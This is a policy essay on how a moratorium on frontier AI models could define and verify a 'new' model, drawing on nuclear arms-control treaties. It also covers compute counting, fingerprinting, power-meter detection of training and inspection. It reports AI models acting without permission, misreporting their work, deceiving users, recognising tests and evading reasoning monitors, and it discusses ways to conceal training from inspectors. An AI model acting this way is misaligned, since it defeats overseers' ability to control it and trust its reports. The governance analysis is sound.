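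Developers can also combine models by averaging their weights. The European Commission counts the compute used to produce all of the combined weights, so merging two separately trained models of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP gives a total of 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is above its threshold. But models usually merge well only if they share an ancestor. If two models start from the same 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP checkpoint and each adds 10²⁴, the total is 7 × 10²⁴ if the shared training is counted once and 1.2 × 10²⁵ if it is counted twice. The Commission's guidelines have no rule for choosing between these totals, although counting the shared training once matches the compute actually used.

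Averaging models' weights takes almost no compute and involves no search for better weights, so it probably isn't a training run under Scher and colleagues' definition. Someone could train eleven copies of an old model on different data, using 9.5 × 10²¹ FLOP for each, and average them. The total would be slightly over 10²³ FLOP, but no single run would need approval. Averaging eleven short runs usually improves a model less than one long run would, so this loophole is narrower than the total compute suggests.

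### Constant small updates

A developer may also update a model every day without ever releasing a distinct new version. The EU's approach handles this fairly well because the provider's duties are continuous and don't depend on when the model became new. SB 53's "substantially modified" test handles it badly because the result depends on which earlier version the developer uses for comparison. Each day's change may be too small to count as substantial against the previous day's version, but the changes eventually add up against the last version the developer reported on. The law lets the developer make that choice in its own framework.

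The limits in the Scher draft depend on where one training run ends and the next begins. Suppose a developer trains an old model with 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP a day for a year, a total of 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP. This exceeds the limit on post-training if it counts as one run, but if each day counts as a separate run, every run is far too small to need approval. The draft defines a run as "any computational process" that optimizes the weights, which leaves unclear whether a process that pauses overnight and resumes in the morning is one run or two.

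The drafters could solve this by applying California's method of counting to their own limit. All training of an old model since the treaty took effect would then count toward that limit, and the developer would have to stop on day 334, no matter how it divided the training.

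## Withdrawn systems that are kept, and the successors that replace them

When a developer replaces a model, it usually keeps the old weights and can put them back into service. Similarly, a country that withdraws a weapon without destroying it can return it to service. The United States and Russia dealt with such weapons in two treaties, and the number of weapons counted under each treaty fell further than the number that existed.

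### Warheads in storage

George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin signed the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty, usually called the Moscow Treaty, in May 2002. Each country had to cut its strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 by the end of 2012. The treaty did not define a strategic warhead and referred instead to statements the two presidents had made in 2001. Bush's statement was about "operationally deployed" warheads, which the United States took to mean those on missiles in silos and submarines, on bombers, or in storage at bomber bases.

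The United States stopped counting a warhead once technicians took it off its missile and moved it to a depot. Neither country had to destroy anything. Russia had wanted irreversible cuts, while the Bush administration wanted a reserve in case relations worsened or one type of warhead developed a fault.

At the end of 2009 the United States had 1,968 operationally deployed strategic warheads, so it had met the treaty's limit three years early. Its total stockpile that September was 5,113, according to figures the government later released, not counting several thousand retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. The limit therefore applied to less than 40 percent of the stockpile. The stockpile had halved since 2002, but the treaty did not require that reduction.

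### Submarine tubes that could be reopened

New START replaced the Moscow Treaty in February 2011 and closed part of this gap. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, but warheads in storage still did not count. A third limit, of 800, covered launchers and bombers whether or not they were deployed, so an empty submarine launch tube counted.

A country could take a launcher off the count without destroying it by converting it so that it could no longer fire a ballistic missile. A bomber came off the count if it could no longer carry nuclear weapons. The United States disabled four of the 24 tubes on each of its 14 missile submarines and converted 41 B-52H bombers to conventional use. When the limits took effect on 5 February 2018, it declared exactly 800 launchers and bombers.

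Russia objected that it could not confirm the converted tubes and bombers were unusable for their old purpose. It also counted four silos that the United States had reclassified as training launchers.

| | American count | Russian count |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers and bombers declared | 800 | 800 |
| Converted submarine tubes | 0 | 56 |
| Converted B-52H bombers | 0 | 41 |
| Silos reclassified for training | 0 | 4 |
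| Total | 800 | 901 |

The United States replied that its procedures complied with the treaty, and that the treaty did not require irreversible conversion. Both governments could be right about the hardware, because a tube that cannot fire a missile today may be able to after some months of work.

If each of the 56 tubes held a missile with eight warheads, the tubes would carry 448 warheads, or 29 percent of the treaty limit. But the United States already had 1,350 deployed warheads in February 2018, so it could have added only 200 before breaking that limit. The tubes would have mattered most after the treaty ended and the limit no longer applied.

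The two governments never settled the dispute. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and did not resume. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would keep to the numerical limits. Putin later offered to observe them for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. New START expired on 5 February 2026 without a binding agreement to replace it.

Congress had already provided $62 million in a July 2025 budget law to convert the submarines' tubes to take additional missiles, but it barred the Pentagon from committing the money before 1 March 2026. This is good evidence that Russia was right about reversibility, but it doesn't show that the United States had broken the treaty.

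### What a halt on deployment can leave running

AI developers can also keep a system while withholding it from the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI keeps its frontier models in isolated environments with no live internet access. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), a Chinese report on the same policy, adds that models in internal deployment can reach the wider internet, Slack and the company's code. An unreleased model may therefore have access to some of the company's most sensitive systems.

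External deployment can also be partial. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organizations first and to paying users over the following days, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*. OpenAI restricted some functions for longer. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company kept the model's strongest hacking abilities from ordinary users. Customers could therefore have the model without some of its functions, so anyone drafting a halt on "release" would have to specify whether unlocking a function later counts.

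Some outsiders use models that have no release date. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers, will have access to some unreleased OpenAI models. A halt that banned all outside access would stop this testing.

Older models meanwhile stay in service. In late November 2026, OpenAI added GPT-6.2 to ordinary ChatGPT conversations for Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise customers, but not yet for Free and Go users (GeekWeek's Polish report, *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest*). A halt on new releases that week would have left the two groups on different models until it ended.

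### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but announced on 28 September that it would not. Its testers had found that the model sometimes continued a task without asking permission, relied on external tools when this was unsafe, and did not accurately tell users what it had done, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was also more deceptive than its predecessor.

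Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorized scope and on reporting its work. It had improved on "laziness", which means giving up when a task gets difficult. Jain described a trade-off between the two, which makes sense because a model that keeps trying has more chances to do something nobody authorized.

OpenAI held back one model, not the whole 6.1 generation. It sold GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model, to developers, and its *Deployment safety* page lists safety documentation for GPT-6.1 Terra. A clause that suspended "GPT-6.1" by name would also have covered models unrelated to the problem.

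GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, 50 days after the announcement. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes GPT-6.1 Astra as scrapped, but OpenAI wrote the next day about "holding back" models like it. If OpenAI only held GPT-6.1 Astra back, the company could still release it.

OpenAI's public comparisons do not establish what the two models share. OpenAI was reportedly still using the base model for further training, which would fit a successor built from the same pretrained weights. In September OpenAI also described larger reinforcement-learning runs "for future versions of Astra", and it had restarted a large run on 28 August. That run could have contributed to GPT-6.1 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra or both. Fifty days is a short time to pretrain a frontier model from scratch, finish its post-training and test it, so a shared base seems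 more likely than a new one. But OpenAI could have started pretraining a separate model months earlier.

How a successor was trained would matter under a moratorium. By the European Commission's method, GPT-6.2 Astra would be the same model as GPT-6.1 Astra if OpenAI had only trained the existing weights further, and a new model if it came from another large pretraining run. Outsiders can't tell which is true from the names or release dates.

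The test results are somewhat clearer, although OpenAI compares the new model with GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September, and not with the model it shelved. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to "omit known obstacles when reporting their work". Honest reporting was one of the two areas where GPT-6.1 Astra had failed. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for the release, has a separate entry for "Blocker Deception", which presumably covers the same problem.

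Matching GPT-6 Astra is a reasonable standard, judging by OpenAI's own measurements. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists tests of whether the model respects warnings, deceives users about its coding and behaves properly when its search tool is broken. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that it received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. However, OpenAI (2026) updated some of the alignment tests on 22 September and added new results for GPT-6 Astra. If GPT-6.2 Astra is compared with the figures published on 3 September, any difference could therefore come from the updated tests rather than the model.

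Under OpenAI's rules, a safety review must have approved GPT-6.2 Astra for release. The levels OpenAI announced alongside the model, "Critical" in cybersecurity and "High" in AI self-improvement, measure how dangerous its abilities could be. Reaching them is a reason for stronger safeguards and doesn't mean the model passed a test.

The new model also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz concludes that similar alignment scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, since a model that recognizes a test could behave well only during the test. The results don't require that conclusion, but they do make a similar score weaker evidence of alignment than it was in September.

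A replacement rule should not count GPT-6.2 Astra as a replacement for GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved. No customer was using the shelved model, so OpenAI withdrew nothing from service. If unreleased models counted, a developer could train a model, shelve it and claim the right to release another in its place.

### Anthropic's hold on general release

In November 2026 Anthropic was withholding some new frontier models from general release and one from full internal deployment. These limits still allowed selected customers to use the models withheld from general release, and some employees to use the one that was not fully deployed. Older models stayed on sale, including the two that Anthropic had released on 9 November.

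According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic argued in August that its guardrails prevented the misaligned behavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Three months later, Anthropic was also holding back models.

Amodei writes that the danger from AI depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". That condition relies on the developer's own judgment and sets no score or date for a hold. Customers can see whether Anthropic has put a model on general sale, but to know whether it was right to release it, they would also need the finding that caused the hold and the evidence that resolved it.

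### Replacing a faulty model during a halt

A halt on deployment also preserves the faults of systems already in use. Suppose that during a halt, a hospital discovers that its AI model will reveal patients' records to anyone who types a certain phrase. If the halt doesn't allow the model to be replaced, the developer can only leave it running or switch it off for every hospital that depends on it.

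Switching a model off can be quick. ITHome reports that OpenAI can stop the output of its research workloads within 35 seconds of an order. Deciding what to run next is harder. The 1922 naval treaty let a navy immediately replace a ship lost by accident. The sunken ship was gone, but a developer that withdraws a faulty model still has its weights.

The fastest remedy is a rollback, which returns users to an earlier version. It gives them no new abilities, and people have already found many of the old version's faults. Attackers may know those faults too. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions) much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, so a rollback from Astra to Sol would make jailbreaks easier.

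The same rollback might help with a different fault, because which version is safer depends on what has gone wrong. Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorized attacks in simulations. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning.

A rollback rule should allow a return only to versions that were in service when the halt began. GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, is older than GPT-6.2 Astra but has never been in service, so switching to it would be a new deployment.

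A patch repairs the fault and keeps the model. The developer can make the repair outside the weights, for example by blocking a tool or filtering answers, which is quick but leaves the underlying ability in place. It can also retrain the model, which may cause new problems. After finding that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol had become easier to jailbreak, OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests the models would refuse. GeekWeek reports that the ChatGPT version of GPT-6.2 refused slightly more legitimate requests than before.

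Retraining a model can also upgrade it. In 1983 the House of Representatives exempted "safety-related improvements" from its nuclear freeze without saying what else such an improvement could change, and a security patch for an AI model raises the same question. A moratorium could require a developer to publish test scores from before and after each patch, and to count all its patches together. OpenAI updated GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in October while they were in use, so inspectors would have to classify such changes routinely under a halt.

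Sometimes neither remedy works, because the fault arose in pretraining and every earlier version has it. The developer then needs a different model with about the same abilities. Somebody has to decide what counts as the same, and evaluators of GPT-6.2 Astra disagreed even on whether it had improved. OpenAI called it and GPT-6.2 Sol the most capable models it had released for cybersecurity, while Irregular, an outside evaluator, found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. On biology, Mowshowitz read OpenAI's own tests as showing very little progress, while Sequitur Research found large improvements.

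If the developer could choose the evaluator, it could probably find one whose tests showed no change. It would be safer to list the dangerous abilities in advance, let an outside body choose the tests, and reject a substitute that beat the old model by more than a set margin on any test. Averaging the scores could hide a large gain in one area behind smaller changes elsewhere. For example, GPT-6.2's largest gain over GPT-6 in OpenAI's internal tests was 24.3 percentage points, in understanding images.

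A cheaper substitute can also greatly increase how much AI people use, even if it only matches the old model on every test. OpenAI reports in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra outscored GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. Even if the two had scored the same, a customer with a fixed budget could have given the new model more than three times as much work.

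A substitute also brings undiscovered faults, which is a reason to try a rollback or a patch first. Since a developer may profit from an upgrade, it has a reason to declare an emergency, so an outside body should confirm the fault. Permission for the substitute should lapse once the developer has repaired the original. If the developer can't repair it, the rule must also specify what happens to the faulty weights.

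### What a reduction would mean for software

Under the Moscow Treaty, moving a warhead into storage counted as a reduction. Several different actions could count as a reduction in AI models, and most are easier to reverse than storing a warhead.

| What the developer reduces | How it could reverse the reduction |
|---|---|
| Users | Reopen their accounts |
| Running copies | Load the weights onto more chips |
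| Access to tools or functions | Change the permissions |
| Stored weights | Train the model again, or find a copy somebody kept |

The number of users is the easiest of these to report and perhaps the least informative. GeekWeek puts ChatGPT's users at 1.2 billion. If OpenAI closed a model to everyone except, say, 1,000 of its own researchers, the number of users would fall by more than 99.999 percent. The chips that had served the public would be free for research, which could speed up the work that a moratorium was meant to slow.

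A limit on the number of running copies deals with this better if it includes internal use. But the number of copies is a poor measure, because a developer can run a copy on faster chips or replace it with a more efficient model. Five thousand copies that each do twice the work of the old ones do as much as ten thousand did before. A limit on the computing used to run models would be harder to get around, though greater efficiency would weaken it too.

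A developer can reduce a particular danger by restricting access to one capability, without withdrawing the model from anyone. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI planned to reduce refusals of cybersecurity requests only for a small, separately approved group. Other customers can still use the model for tasks such as spreadsheets. But the capability remains in the weights, and OpenAI can give more people access by approving them.

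Of the four, only deletion might meet the standard the United States and the Soviet Union set in 1974 for dismantled launchers. Under that standard, restoring an old launcher should not take substantially less time than building a new one. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a single disk. A developer that keeps the disk can restore the model in hours or days, while training it again might take months.

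An inspector who watches a developer erase a model from one disk can't be sure that no other copy exists. The developer also keeps its training data and methods, which it could use to retrain the model. If training efficiency triples each year, the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, retraining after two years would take only a ninth of the original computing.

Deleting a model also has drawbacks for safety, because the developer can't roll back to it and investigators can't examine it. ITPro reports that OpenAI's outside assessors may receive model checkpoints for their evaluations. If OpenAI had deleted GPT-6.1 Astra in September, nobody could later have checked whether GPT-6.2 Astra had corrected its faults.

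Encrypted storage would avoid some of this. OpenAI already encrypts its checkpoints for security. Under a moratorium, a developer could encrypt a withdrawn model and give part of the key to an outside body, which would release it only for an approved investigation or rollback. The model would count as withdrawn but not destroyed, a category the Moscow Treaty lacked. This would work only if the developer had not kept an unencrypted copy.

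None of these measures would work for a model whose weights are public. In July 2025, OpenAI delayed its first open model in years to run more safety tests. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety* quotes Altman explaining that "once weights are out, they can’t be pulled back".

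## One draft clause tested against ten changes to a model

The clause below would halt new models. It is an illustration with invented dates and numbers, and no government or group has proposed it.

> **Specimen clause (illustration only)**
>
> 1. *Activity.* A developer that has trained any model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP shall not train a new model or put one into service, whether for customers or for its own staff.
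> 2. *Measure.* A model is new if it fails the test in the annex.
> 3. *Baseline.* The test compares a model with the version it would replace, as that version stood on 1 January 2027. The developer shall deposit an encrypted copy of each such version with the inspectorate.
> 4. *Replacement.* A changed version that passes the test may enter service if the developer withdraws the old one within 30 days. Withdrawing a model creates no right to a new one.
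> 5. *Exemptions.* The developer may run safety tests on any model it already has. It may also repair a security fault that the inspectorate has confirmed, if the repair raises the model's score by no more than one point.
> 6. *End.* The halt ends on 31 December 2027, or earlier if the inspectorate certifies that every developer's monitors have caught 99 of 100 staged escapes.

The result depends mostly on which of four tests the annex contains. Suppose the developer's main model took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, has 500 billion weights and scored 150 on an agreed index of ability on 1 January. The developer has since retrained it twice, each time with 15 percent of the original compute, and it now scores 151.

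- **Share of compute.** A change makes the model new if it takes more than one third of the original compute, as in the European Commission's guidelines.
- **Cumulative compute.** The limit is also one third, but it applies to all the training since 1 January that went into the model's weights, adapting California's method of adding up changes.
- **Shared base weights.** A model is new only if it does not descend from the baseline weights, much as American law classifies a warhead by its core.
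- **Measured ability.** A model is new if it scores more than two points above the baseline, a fixed margin like SALT II's five percent.

Both compute tests include the computing used to generate training data. If a model starts from random weights, all its training counts as the change.

### Ten changes and four tests

Each row below is a separate change. The percentages in the cumulative column are totals since 1 January.

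| Change | Compute, as a share of the original | Score | Share of compute | Cumulative compute | Shared base weights | Measured ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security patch | 0.01% | 151 | Existing | Existing (30%) | Existing | Existing |
| Small fine-tune | 5% | 151 | Existing | New (35%) | Existing | Existing |
| Reinforcement learning | 40% | 156 | New | New (70%) | Existing | New |
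| Distillation into a model with 20 billion weights | 4% | 147 | Existing | Existing (4%) | New | Existing |
| Continued pretraining from a checkpoint saved in 2026 | 30% | 154 | Existing | Existing (30%) | Existing | New |
| Average of two copies of the current model, each trained further | 20% for each copy | 153 | Existing | New (70%) | Existing | New |
| New tools around unchanged weights | 0% | 157 with the tools | Existing | Existing (30%) | Existing | New |
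| Compression to a quarter of the size | 0% | 150 | Existing | Existing (30%) | Existing | Existing |
| Fresh run with better methods | 50% | 155 | New | New (50%) | New | New |
| New name | 0% | 151 | Existing | Existing (30%) | Existing | Existing |

The tests agree on only four changes: the patch, the compression, the fresh run and the new name.

The reinforcement learning raises the score by five points, and only the base-weights test permits it. Further training always starts from the existing weights, so the base-weights test alone can't limit a model's ability.

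The small fine-tune hardly changes the model, but it raises the total since January from 30 to 35 percent. With a running total, even a harmless change may put a developer over the limit. A developer with 3 percent of its allowance left would probably save it. Without the exemption for repairs, a developer that had used up its allowance couldn't fix a security fault.

The cumulative test misses earlier training when the developer returns to an old checkpoint. Going back to weights saved in 2026 removes the two later retrainings from the model's history, so the total restarts from zero. The developer loses whatever the model gained from those retrainings, but the new version still ends up three points ahead of the current one. A better annex would count all training since January on every copy of the baseline model, including copies the developer later abandoned, which would bring the total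 to 60 percent.

Merging shows why the share test is weak. Neither copy used more than 20 percent, so no single change exceeds one third, but the training behind the merged model adds up to 70 percent.

The distilled model counts as new only under the base-weights test. It scores three points below the baseline but has a twenty-fifth as many weights, so it needs roughly a twenty-fifth of the computing to produce each token. Someone who wants to limit how capable the best available model is could accept it, but someone worried about the total amount of work AI does might not.

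Whether the distilled model counts as new also depends on which model the developer chooses to replace. If it replaces a small model that scored 135, it is 12 points above its baseline and counts as new under the ability test. If it replaces the main model, it passes, but paragraph 4 then requires the developer to withdraw the main model, which few developers would want to do.

The new tools raise the score by six points without changing the weights. If inspectors test the model without them, it still scores 151. If they test it with the developer's own tools, connecting a search engine could breach the halt. Inspectors could instead test both versions with the same standard tools. This would detect a model that had learned to use tools better, but it would miss an improvement in the tools themselves, even though customers would notice it.

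All four tests stop the fresh run, though the two compute tests may not stop it for long. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly improvement in training efficiency. At that rate, a developer could match the original model with one third of its compute after twelve months, just as the clause expires. If the halt continued for a second year, a fresh model that matched the original would pass both compute tests and the ability test, and only the base-weights test would identify it as new.

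If a model counted as new when it failed either the cumulative test or the ability test, the clause would stop six of the ten changes. If a model had to fail both, the clause would stop only three and would allow the old checkpoint that gained four points over the baseline. The two tests work better at different stages. Inspectors could use the cumulative total before training to decide which changes need permission, and the measured score afterwards to decide which resulting models may be deployed.

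### How a model differs from a missile

American analysts could estimate the SS-19's volume from a distance, and START inspectors could measure a missile's first stage. An AI model has no physical dimensions for inspectors to measure, and a copy of its weights is easy to hide.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places large AI clusters between missile silos and fermenters, drawing on a comparison by the scholars Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Missile silos are large, stay in one place and are easy to tell apart from other buildings. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the plant around it may contain commercial secrets. Large AI clusters need thousands of advanced chips and a great deal of power, but the same cluster can serve customers, permitted research and military programs.

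Training runs are also harder to observe than missile tests, which require a flight. They take place indoors, on chips that may have been running a model for customers an hour earlier.

Training compute is an imperfect guide to a model's ability, as size was to a missile's, and the relation between compute and ability also changes from year to year. Daley therefore considers training compute reasonable to monitor for now, but not permanently.

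A late discovery also does more harm when the violation is a trained model. In 1976 the Soviet Union could finish its dismantling a few months late with little military effect. If inspectors discover a forbidden model only after someone has trained and copied it, the discovery "provides information, not a warning", in Daley's words.

Inspections can also expose secrets. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Daley argues that each number reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept, not seismology. The treaty the two countries signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

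He expects the same dispute over AI, but worse, because what inspectors might learn is valuable. A company that fears espionage restricts access, which leaves more doubt and leads the other side to ask for more access. He would like monitoring systems that reveal as little as possible beyond whether a developer has complied, but he calls it conjecture that this could work against a determined state.

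### Checking that a model is unchanged

The simplest claim to verify is that a model hasn't changed at all. Inspectors can calculate a hash, a short code computed from all the model's weights, for both the deposited copy and the file in use. If the hashes match, the files are almost certainly identical. Of the ten changes, only the new name and the new tools would leave the hash unchanged.

A matching file doesn't prove that the company is using it to answer customers. Inspectors could record a sample of questions and answers, rerun the questions on the deposited weights and compare the results. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviewed eight proposed systems of AI controls. Seven included on-site inspectors, but only three included rerunning declared work, which is the more useful check for a swapped model.

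Rerunning is tricky because the same weights can give slightly different answers on different runs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) outlines ways to control this variation, but many of the technologies it describes still need building or stress-testing.

Inspectors also need to know that the recorded questions and answers are genuine. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose putting devices on every cable that carries data into or out of a data center. The devices would hash the data, and an auditor could later demand the originals and check them against the hashes. The team had not yet built a demonstration device, which it expected to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for a few months.

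### Fingerprints of changed models

A hash can't distinguish a patched model from a different one, so researchers have developed tests for whether one model descends from another. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) compare two networks block by block (a block is one of the repeated units that make up a network). They multiply together the weight matrices in each block, remove a pattern that even independently trained networks share, and measure how closely the remainders match. Identical models score 1, and unrelated models score close to 0.

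| Relation to the original | Score |
|---|---|
| Compressed | 0.999 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.980 |
| 30 to 70 percent of the weights removed | 0.937 on average |
| CodeLlama, made from Llama 2 by extensive further pretraining | 0.336 |
| Distilled | 0.002 |
| Trained independently | 0.003 |

Except for CodeLlama, these results come from small models with about 30 million weights. They suggest that inspectors could apply the base-weights test to most of the ten changes, but they don't measure ability. A harmless patch and a round of reinforcement learning that greatly improved a model might both score near 1.

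The method requires the weights of both models, and the models must have the same number of blocks and the same width. So it probably couldn't compare the distilled model in the ten cases with its much larger teacher. It also can't show which of two related models came first.

Other fingerprints fill some of these gaps. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) found that a pattern in a model's attention weights survived a documented conversion to a different architecture. Such a fingerprint would help if a developer copied old weights into a larger network and called the result new. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) recovered the proportions used to merge several models, in one case to within 0.011 of the published values.

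They also report that more than 60 percent of models on Hugging Face's public site have no documented parent model, and that nobody verifies the optional field for recording one. A renamed model there could easily pass for an original.

*Who Built This Model?* (2026) describes a way to distinguish models that share a base from models that only belong to the same series. An inspector with both sets of weights could use such a method to investigate whether OpenAI built GPT-6.2 Astra from the model it shelved. Outsiders who can see only a model's answers have a weaker test. *TokenPrint* (2026) searched 33 candidates for the base model behind each of five distilled models, and ranked the correct base first for one and second for the other four.

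Researchers have mostly tested whether these fingerprints survive attempts to hide a model's descent. Thakur and Khoury's score stayed the same when they rearranged a network's internal structure without changing its answers. The Scher draft gives developers a reason to hide descent, because it limits retraining old models more tightly than training new ones. Under the base-weights version of the specimen clause, a developer would instead want a new model to look like an old one. It could do this without forging a fingerprint, by starting from the old weights.

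### Detecting undeclared training

A developer could also do prohibited training while claiming to only serve customers. During a large training run, chips calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether an outside meter could detect this rhythm. In simulations, the method detected at least 96 percent of unconcealed runs from five minutes of data, with a 1 percent false alarm rate.

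In simulations of developers trying to hide, the most successful method escaped detection in 13 percent of day-long runs, but in a small experiment it needed about 93 percent more compute to reach the same result. Hiding would be expensive if this finding holds for much larger models, which nobody has tested.

The meter detects a rhythm, and some other computing has a similar one. Permitted fine-tuning would also set it off, and the method can't show how large a run is or which model the developer is training. The meter would be useful under a rule that allowed no training on a cluster. Under the specimen clause, which allows some retraining, an alarm would only give inspectors a reason to ask for the records.

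Evidence from real hardware is still narrow. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) used 930 ordinary five-second recordings and 680 adversarial ones, covering 17 open models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, all from one Nvidia H200 chip. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) also used an H200, with periods of training hidden inside declared customer service. Kimpson and colleagues cite 97 percent accuracy for a fast probe on a single chip's power supply, but expect that inspectors will rarely get such close access.

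Monitoring a known data center doesn't help find a secret one. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find facilities above 10 megawatts, enough power for about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Epoch AI located facilities housing only 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, although it looked only for large sites.

The size of the permitted run determines how much this matters. A lower limit restricts declared developers more but is easier to break in secret. If each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a hidden site with 1,000 of them would take nearly ten months to reach the specimen clause's retraining limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, but only about three days to reach the Scher draft's limit of 10²³ FLOP for retraining an old model.

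*The Closing Window* suggests states that didn't trust the monitoring could show each other every workload or switch their chips off under inspection. Switching the chips off would be much easier to verify, but it would extend a halt on new models to all use of those chips.

### Training records and people inside the company

To tell a permitted change from a forbidden one, inspectors need to know which weights a run started from, what data it used and how much compute it took. Scher and colleagues would require developers to provide saved checkpoints and the final model on request. An inspector could use the checkpoints to follow a model from one version to the next and rerun a short stretch of its training.

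Records can be false, however. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) concludes that methods for proving that particular data trained a particular model still need research before anyone can use them. Inspectors could check the submitted data for prohibited material, but they could not be certain that the developer had submitted everything.

Baker and colleagues suggest adding up the computing used for all declared work and comparing it with the total estimated from power meters. A large gap would point to undeclared work. They designed their methods to oversee thousands of chips running for months, so these would suit the fresh run in the ten cases better than the distillation, which 5,000 H100s could finish in a week.

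Interviews and whistleblower programs are closer to ready because they require no new technology. Baker and colleagues caution that it is unclear how effective these methods would be, since that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A secret fresh training run would probably involve a large team, but two or three engineers might be able to distill a model.

Evaluators embedded in a company could combine these checks by reading the job records, asking staff about them and testing the model themselves. METR's work inside Anthropic shows that a company will accept such an arrangement voluntarily, but not that it would work against a company determined to cheat. AI Futures Project thinks protected whistleblowers and interviews might be enough, if the government imposed harsh penalties, to check how a company divides its compute, but it would still prefer auditors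 with extensive access.

### The debate over nuclear comparisons

Supporters of the nuclear comparison often begin with the scale of the danger. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) uses nuclear arms control as its main model because nuclear weapons and AI both involve existential risks and because AI researchers already know the basic ideas of deterrence, though it accepts that no historical analogy fully captures AI. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties the strongest precedents for binding AI rules. These treaties combine legal duties with technical inspections and cover materials that also have peaceful uses.

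Critics reply that AI is too widely useful and too widely spread for the comparison with nuclear weapons to hold. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that the comparison exaggerates how well governments could control the spread of models. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) noted that tens of firms and countries develop AI, and recommended focusing on norms of responsible behavior instead of trying to lock down development. NIPP (2026), an American defence-policy institute, calls it a "category error" to apply arms control's method of counting and capping weapons to AI, which it describes as a competition over computing, chip factories and talent.

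The critics are largely right about models, which nobody can count reliably once people have copied the weights. Their objection is weaker against rules on chips. Two of the three inputs that NIPP lists are physical, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need and only one makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could count chips much as they once counted launchers. But counting chips wouldn't settle a dispute over replacement, because a developer can train a successor on the same chips that ran the old model.

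The nuclear comparison can also be useful where inspections fail. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that when researchers consider formal verification unworkable, they draw on other parts of nuclear history, including norms, openness between governments and contacts among experts. These could make a violation less likely, but they wouldn't show whether a particular model was new.

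Daley calls the analogy "methodological, not strategic". Arms control offers ways to think about what inspectors can observe and how much doubt governments will accept. But some arms control agreements depended on both sides accepting that they were roughly equal and vulnerable to each other. A country that expected a lasting monopoly from winning an AI race might have no comparable reason to hold back, however well the parties had defined a new model.
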